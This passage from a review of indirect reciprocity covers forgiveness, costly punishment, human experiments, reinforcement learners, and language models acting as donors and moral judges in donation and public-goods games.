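Generous scoring, a forgiving version of image scoring, is more stable than image scoring itself. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tests whether two kinds of forgiveness also help the leading eight. With assessment generosity, an observer who should call someone bad sometimes calls them good. With action generosity, a donor who should refuse to help sometimes helps anyway, without changing their opinion of the recipient.

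Forgiving a defector in judgment can have the same effect as an assessment error. Suppose Dan never helps anyone, and Ana, Ben and Cleo are discriminators who all know it. Ana then forgives Dan and considers him good, but nobody else knows this. When Ben later refuses to help Dan, Ana considers Ben bad for refusing a good person. She may then refuse to help Ben, and Cleo, who still considers Ben good, will condemn her for it.

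If Ana instead helps Dan while still considering him bad, she and Ben continue to agree about him, so she approves when Ben refuses to help him. The others can see her help and judge it by the norm they all share.

Schmid and colleagues measured this in a population with equal shares of L1, ALLC and ALLD players, 5% perception errors and 5% generosity. They then let the strategies compete in the long run, with 50 players and moderate generosity.

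| Generosity of L1 players | L1 players considered bad by each other | ALLD players considered good by L1 players | Long-run share of ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% | 65.8% |
| In judgment | 12.5% | 13.9% | 78.6% |
| In action | 10.9% | 7.4% | 67.0% |

Forgiving in judgment almost doubled the share of defectors with good reputations and made discriminators think slightly worse of each other. Forgiving in action slightly improved opinions but also gave defectors unearned help, and for L1 the harm from this outweighed the benefit of better opinions.

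Both kinds of forgiveness made L1 slightly harder for ALLC to invade, because generous discriminators refuse fewer people. They also made L1 less able to replace ALLD, and this effect was larger.

Only L7 gained from generosity. Action generosity raised its long-run share from 24.3% to 27.4%, and cooperation was highest when L7 players helped about 8% of the people they would normally refuse. L2 did best without generosity. Under L2, observers condemn good donors who help bad recipients, so a generous donor gives up c and may also lose reputation, whereas under generous scoring helping always counts in the donor's favor. L3 to L6 and L8 failed with or without forgiveness.

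The simulations applied the same rate of forgiveness to all situations. Schmid and colleagues suggest that people might do better by forgiving some offenses more readily than others, for example by forgiving someone who helped a bad person more readily than someone who refused to help a good one.

### When costly punishment pays

A donor gives up nothing by refusing to help, but with costly punishment the donor gives up α to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by β. Under a second-order norm with public reputations, a good reputation is worth b if donors refuse to help bad recipients, and b + β if they punish them.

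Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak concluded in 2009 that punishment is rarely efficient in indirect reciprocity. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, rederives their result and extends it. If observers make only assessment errors, discriminators who refuse need (1 − 2μ)b > c, as before. Discriminators who punish are stable when (1 − 2μ)(b + β) is greater than both c and α. Each earns

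(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β),

where the second term is the cost of punishing people with bad reputations and being punished when one's own is bad.

With α = 1 and β = 3, each unit spent on punishment takes away three. In the running example, punishing raises the highest error rate that cooperation can withstand only from 40% to about 44%. At that rate punishers earn 0.5, compared with 2.4 for refusers at 40%. Frequent errors give many good people bad reputations, so punishers spend much of their gains on punishing each other.

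If the benefit is only 1.5, refusing is stable up to an error rate of about 17%. At 20%, punishing is stable, but each player earns −0.4, which is less than under universal defection.

In Murase's new case, defectors disguise refusals as help, so observers often miss them. Let ξ be the probability that observers recognize a refusal. In the running example, with 5% assessment errors, refusing to help bad recipients keeps defectors out if ξ is above 22%. Punishing bad recipients is enough if ξ is above 14%. The table gives the payoffs for ξ = 20%.

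| How discriminators treat bad recipients | Discriminators | ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse them | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| Punish them | 3.60 | 2.87 |

ALLD invades unless discriminators punish, in which case it earns much less than they do. The discriminators lose only 0.2 because overlooked refusals don't harm anyone who helps, so 95% of discriminators keep good reputations and few people need punishing. With a benefit of 1.5, punishment lowers the share of refusals that observers must recognize to keep ALLD out from 74% to 25%.

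Discriminators might leave the punishing to others. Under the most robust of the punishing norms, observers prevent this by condemning donors who only refuse to help a bad recipient instead of punishing them. A player who helps good recipients but never punishes then earns 3.29 in the example. An ALLC player earns 3.24 because observers condemn helping bad recipients too, so this norm also blocks the indirect route to invasion.

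Missing information raises a similar problem. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* shows that when observers sometimes miss an act and keep their old opinion, the conditions for stable cooperation don't change if reputations are public. Each act is less likely to affect the donor's reputation, but each reputation lasts proportionally longer, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel when opinions are private, because observers who miss different acts disagree more.

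In the second case, donors and observers sometimes have no information about the recipient. A norm can then sustain full cooperation only if donors help strangers as well as good recipients. If the recipient's reputation is known with probability q, refusing to help bad recipients can sustain cooperation only if qb > c, as Nowak and Sigmund found. If donors punish bad recipients instead, q(b + β) must exceed both c and α. In the running example, with almost no other errors, punishment lowers the minimum q from 20% to 12.5%. Punishment barely lowers payoffs because almost everyone has a good reputation, so both kinds of discriminator earn close to 4.

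Whether punishment helps depends on which mistakes people make. It works when defectors escape notice or recipients are unknown, as long as donors treat unknown people as good. It works badly when assessment errors or failed attempts to help give many cooperators bad reputations.

These models assume that people can't tell when nobody is watching. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) considers "hypocritical" players, who help in public and refuse in private. Such players can keep a good reputation while often defecting, so a norm that stops ALLD may not stop them.

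Experiments with people also suggest that punishment has limits. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had participants play a four-round group game in which they could contribute to a common pool. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, and some could pay to reduce others' earnings, at the same rate of one to three. The option to gossip increased both cooperation and earnings. The option to punish lowered earnings and increased cooperation only in the last two rounds, with no overall effect. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, people punish much less often when they can also build reputations, and they direct the remaining punishment at free-riders.

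The calculations for punishment all assume public reputations. Murase suggests that punishment might be especially useful when opinions are private, because it could help observers distinguish donors who enforce a norm from free-riders. If Ana gave up some of her own payoff to punish Ben instead of just refusing to help him, selfishness would not explain her choice well. But observers who disagree about Ben would still disagree about whether he deserved it, and a mistaken punishment leaves both players worse off than a mistaken refusal.

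## Tests with people, reinforcement learners and language models

The models described so far assign every player a norm and predict who can invade. Experiments can show which norms people and artificial agents use, whether they excuse justified refusals, how much their judgments vary, and whether defectors profit.

### How people treat those who refuse a defector

In an experiment in 2000, Wedekind and Milinski found that people consider a recipient's past choices when deciding whether to give. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes how eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, each acting six times as donor and six times as recipient. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices, then decided whether to pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than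 those who got nothing.

This result fits image scoring and simple standing equally well. To separate the two, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, ran 23 groups of seven people for 16 rounds. They secretly told one person in each group, the "NO player", to refuse every time. Image scorers and standing players would both refuse to help the NO player, but only image scorers would also refuse to help people who had refused the NO player.

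The participants behaved much more like image scorers. When they could help someone who had turned down the NO player, they refused almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. They also seemed to expect this treatment, because people who refused the NO player were more generous to everyone else. They would have had no reason to compensate if others excused the refusal.

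In 12 of the groups, donors also learned how the recipient's recipients had behaved, which they would need to know to recognize a justified refusal. This made no obvious difference, probably because everyone had already watched every interaction. Milinski and colleagues suggest that standing may demand too much working memory. With image scoring, observers don't have to trace a chain of earlier choices, and somebody with a score of +15 still looks helpful to an observer who missed a few events.

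Image scoring probably also did less harm in this experiment than in models with only two labels. With one NO player among six possible recipients, someone who refuses only that player does so about one time in six and keeps a high score.

Other evidence suggests that people do care about context. *Reputation based cooperation* reports a behavioral experiment in which people sought information about the behavior of those whom a recipient had previously helped or refused to help.

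### Neither good nor bad

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people how they judge a refusal to help. They recruited 200 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing service for each of three experiments. In the first, Alice, a restaurant worker, asks her colleague Bob to take over her night shift, and Bob agrees or refuses. Alice either often covers for others or often skips shifts for selfish reasons. In the second, Alice asks a neighbor for personal advice. In the third, an anonymous donor decides whether to give to someone who gave in all or none of their five previous turns.

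Participants rated the donor on three five-point statements, such as "Bob is a reliable person". The total could range from 3 to 15, with 9 as the neutral midpoint. The table gives the median ratings.

| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
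| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Participants' ratings of donors who refused to help a bad recipient had a single peak in the middle. If some participants had used image scoring and others simple standing, there would have been two peaks, one low and one high. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that most people withhold judgment and leave the donor's reputation unchanged.

If that is right, people judge by L1, one of the leading eight. Under L1, a donor's reputation stays the same after refusing a bad recipient, so defectors can't repair theirs by refusing each other. But a neutral total can also result from mixed feelings, since somebody who considers Bob reliable but dislikes him may give him about 9 points. The experiments also didn't test whether people act as L1 prescribes, which includes helping everyone when their own reputation is bad.

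The ratings help explain why this study's results differ from the earlier one's. People rated a refusal three points higher if the recipient was bad in the two everyday stories, but only one point higher in the donation game. People playing an anonymous game for money may therefore excuse justified refusals much less than they would at work or among neighbors.

People also disagreed with each other. In all three experiments, at least a quarter of the participants gave a neutral or better rating to a donor who refused a *good* recipient. This disagreement isn't an assessment error in the models, but it has a similar effect, because observers who disagree about a donor will later disagree about anyone who refuses that donor.

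These experiments show how people treat a defector, but they were too short to show whether defection would spread as people copied successful players. Other experiments show when people choose to defect. Semmann, Milinski and colleagues gave each participant two pseudonyms for a game in which players pay into a shared pool, and only one of the names carried over to a helping game. People contributed much more under that name. In a related experiment, contributions stayed high while the two games alternated, but collapsed after round 16 if the experimenters had announced that no more helping rounds would follow. These participants were closer to the hypocritical players of Ohtsuki and colleagues than to ALLD players, who defect even when others are watching.

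### Learners who discover defection themselves

In an evolutionary model, defection starts with a mutant who never helps anyone, and it spreads when others copy that player. Reinforcement learners can start defecting without a mutant, because they try out actions and repeat those that have brought the highest rewards. Even a cooperative learner therefore sometimes refuses to help and finds out what reward that brings.

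*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* studies agents that use a method called Q-learning. Each agent sees its own reputation and its partner's, and stores an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking at random. Afterwards, it moves the estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards

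payoff now + γ × (best estimate in the next situation).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future. Defection invades within an agent when its estimate for refusing rises above its estimate for helping. Because all agents experiment at the same time, many can turn to defection without copying anyone, and each can later turn back.

The researchers prove that learners can stably follow a rule if each action it prescribes has a higher expected return than the alternative when the others also follow it. This resembles Glynatsi and colleagues' test for an ESS, which also compares helping and refusing in each situation.

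Under image scoring, an agent that refuses a good recipient saves c now. Its next partner notices the bad reputation with probability q and refuses to help, which costs the agent b. Discriminators therefore keep helping good recipients if γqb is greater than c, or

γq > c/b.

This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with the agent's discount factor γ in place of the probability of another round. In the simulations, 100 agents played with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. Helping then returns about 4.5 for a cost of 1, and discriminators would keep helping at any γ above 0.22.

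These agents learned to stop playing ALLD, and their exploration probably made this easier. At first they explored all the time, so they helped good recipients half the time, while the rules of the simulation made them always refuse bad ones. A good reputation was therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 from the start, which was more than the cost of helping. A lone discriminator among ALLD players gains nothing from a good reputation, because ALLD players help no one.

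The ban on helping bad recipients also keeps discriminators from switching to ALLC, as image scorers otherwise would. The researchers found the same weakness in repeated games between two partners. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, isn't stable because the best reply to it is ALLC if γ > c/b and ALLD otherwise.

The leading eight don't need such a ban. If agents always see reputations and rarely explore, all eight norms are stable when γ > c/b. In simulations, agents that started as unconditional defectors (ALLD) learned each of the eight strategies.

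Chance helps learners escape defection. They update their estimates from batches of experiences, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. In a separate test with a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, learners left defection faster with small batches and stayed trapped with large ones. Batch size thus plays a similar role to population size in the evolutionary models, where chance matters more in small populations.

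The model has no assessment errors, and all agents share the same reputations. Public errors would probably change little, since the leading eight tolerate them well. Private errors could be a greater threat, as they are in the evolutionary models.

### When learners never discriminate

Other reinforcement learners have cooperated less readily. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which Q-learners saw public reputation labels in a donation game. Cooperation arose only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

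Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the long path between an act and its reward. If an agent helps Ben, the return comes later from Dan, who has heard about it from Ben. Standard methods treat everything in between as noise. Many of their learners end up giving everybody the same amount, which makes them roughly ALLC or ALLD players.

In the test, one learner joined a population whose other members followed a fixed version of simple standing or stern judging. Donors chose how much to give, from nothing to the full amount, and recipients then rated them on a continuous scale. None of the four established learning methods discriminated in any setting that required it.

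The study's own method first estimates how the other agents respond to reputations, using only public information. It then calculates how each action would affect the learner's later payoffs through those responses. With this method, the learner discriminated by reputation and reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Its ratings of donors also came to depend on context.

The Q-learners that succeeded had an easier task, with only two actions and four situations to distinguish. The experiment by Lin and colleagues is also narrower than a test of invasion. It shows that a selfish agent can learn to fit into a community that already discriminates, but not whether a whole population of such learners would remain cooperative.

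### Language models as donors

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on eight language models. They instructed each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff in a donation game. No two agents met more than once, so helping could benefit the donor only if others heard about it. In one version of the game, others heard nothing, while in the other, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five graded tones.

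The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

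Without gossip, selfish players should always refuse to donate, and the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four rows) did so. With gossip, cooperation can be stable if γ is at least c/b, although universal refusal is also stable. Most of the agents reached high cooperation, but the evidence is thin because each agent made only four donation decisions per run and the researchers repeated each setting only five times. The standard error for Qwen3 is 24 percentage points.

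To see whether defectors profit, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as its refusals became known, so it could exploit them only for a time, like a newcomer in Nowak and Sigmund's model.

A harder test used two defectors who praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most language models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two defectors because they checked the messages against their own experience. With the remaining language models, the defectors did at least as well as everyone else. This comparison of earnings comes closest to the test for invasion in the theoretical models.

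These two tests cover only the direct route. Some chat models also cooperated in games with a known last round, where selfish players should always refuse, so they behaved somewhat like ALLC players. A population with many such agents might be easier for defectors to exploit, but neither test covers this.

The agents occasionally made errors in their messages by praising defectors or criticizing cooperators. When donors refused to help, reasoning models mostly criticized them, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. Zhu and colleagues classified these comments by what the donor did, without considering whom the donor refused, so the tally doesn't show whether the agents excused justified refusals.

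When the researchers replaced messages with a signal of 1 or 0, like the two labels in the theory, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

In these tests, reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models did. If that pattern continues, newer, stronger models may identify defectors more reliably, but they may also refuse to help whenever nobody will hear about the refusal.

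### Language models as judges

People may also ask language models to judge others for them. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of somebody who helped or refused to help. The descriptions varied in the recipient's reputation, the names and the situation, and the models had to label the donor good or bad.

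All the models except Llama 2 7B approved of helping good recipients and condemned refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but they differed on whether refusing them was acceptable. Smaller and older models tended towards image scoring, while larger and newer ones tended towards simple standing and so excused justified refusals more often. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

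Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could be ALLC, ALLD or discriminators, with a benefit five times the cost and 1% error rates. The table gives the average cooperation when all players see the same reputations.

| Norm | Cooperation | Models close to it or leaning towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple standing | 75% | newer versions in most families |
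| Image scoring | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | 24% | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part |

The difference between the first two rows is consistent with payoffs under public reputations, where ALLC players earn less than discriminators, by a wider margin under stern judging than under simple standing.

Private reputations reversed the ranking of the models. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's still supported a moderate amount, as the theory predicts for stern judging and image scoring respectively.

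GPT-4o's judgments came close to simple standing but produced little cooperation. It sometimes approved of refusing a good recipient, which lets defectors keep good reputations. Its verdicts also varied more than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nearly all the models judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by the names, and even more depending on the situation. Two people who described the same refusal in different settings could therefore get different verdicts from the same model and disagree about the donor, as they would after private errors.

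Pires and colleagues also tried to change the models' norms with extra instructions. When they told four models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. That shift would reduce cooperation if the model had previously used simple standing and everyone shared its verdicts, but it would make the model more robust to private disagreement. Asking the models to imagine themselves as the donor had mixed effects, moving Phi-4 towards simple standing and Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning.

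### Groups with one bad member

A donor is harder to judge when facing several people at once. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, three players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by R and divides it equally. Contributors get back R/3 from their own payment, so contributing costs 1 − R/3 and gives R/3 to each of the other two players. At R = 2.14, the total benefit to others is about five times the cost, as in the running example.

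The researchers checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm with an action rule. With error rates of 2%, 128 combinations maintained high cooperation even when R was only 1.1. The researchers summarize their shared features as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both of the others have good reputations. If exactly one of the others has a bad reputation, a good player refuses to contribute and keeps their good reputation.

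Players' behavior when both of the others are bad hardly matters, because defectors rarely become common enough for this to happen. The rule works by denying help to defectors as soon as one appears.

Because of this strictness, mistakes do more harm in groups than in pairs. Suppose 5% of intended contributions fail and observers make assessment errors 5% of the time. Each co-player then has a bad reputation about 10% of the time, and a good player won't contribute if either co-player has one. Including the failed contributions, the group loses about 25% of the gains from cooperation, compared with about 15% in pairs.

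The rule nevertheless keeps defectors out easily. For small error rates, ALLD can't invade if

R > 1 + (2/3)μ + k(e + μ),

where k is 0, 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on the norm. With both error rates at 5%, the threshold lies between 1.03 and 1.23, far below the 2.14 of the running example.

A population can still collapse without any defectors, because reputations have a tipping point under 12 of the 128 combinations. Under these norms, players with bad reputations can recover only in groups with enough good members, and such groups hardly ever form when good players are scarce.

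The tipping point appears only if observers wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them. In the researchers' main example, the rates were 5% for wrong condemnations and 0.01% for wrong approvals. Under one norm they examined in detail, there was no tipping point as long as wrong condemnations were at most about 20 times as common as wrong approvals. When the two rates are equal, as in the running example, reputations recover from any starting point. Some mistaken approval therefore helps a group recover, although it also makes defectors harder to identify.

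The researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game. They called the two actions X and Y in the prompts, to avoid the moral overtones of "cooperate" and "defect", and repeated each question 50 times. Given only the rules of the game and everyone's reputations, both models approved of contributing and condemned refusing in nearly every situation, much as image scorers do.

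One longer prompt described what the leading eight have in common, and a second explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Each made the models more willing to approve of refusals, especially when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good player's refusal less than half the time.

The researchers conclude that current language models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably. But the models rate most refusals to help as bad, so free riders don't keep good reputations. The models are lenient towards people who help free riders and harsh towards people who stop helping them. A good player who meets one free rider therefore has a reason to keep paying into a pool that the free rider shares.

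This conclusion comes from the theory, not from simulating players judged by these models. It may be too pessimistic, since Suzuki and Akiyama found that image scoring in groups of three can sustain a mixture of discriminators and ALLC players that keeps defectors out.

The researchers queried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Earlier trends are a poor guide to how the newer models would judge. Pires and colleagues found that newer versions were moving towards simple standing, yet GPT-5, which is newer than any model they tested, judged much like an image scorer. Neither study put the same questions to both sets of models, so the difference may come from the prompts or the group setting.
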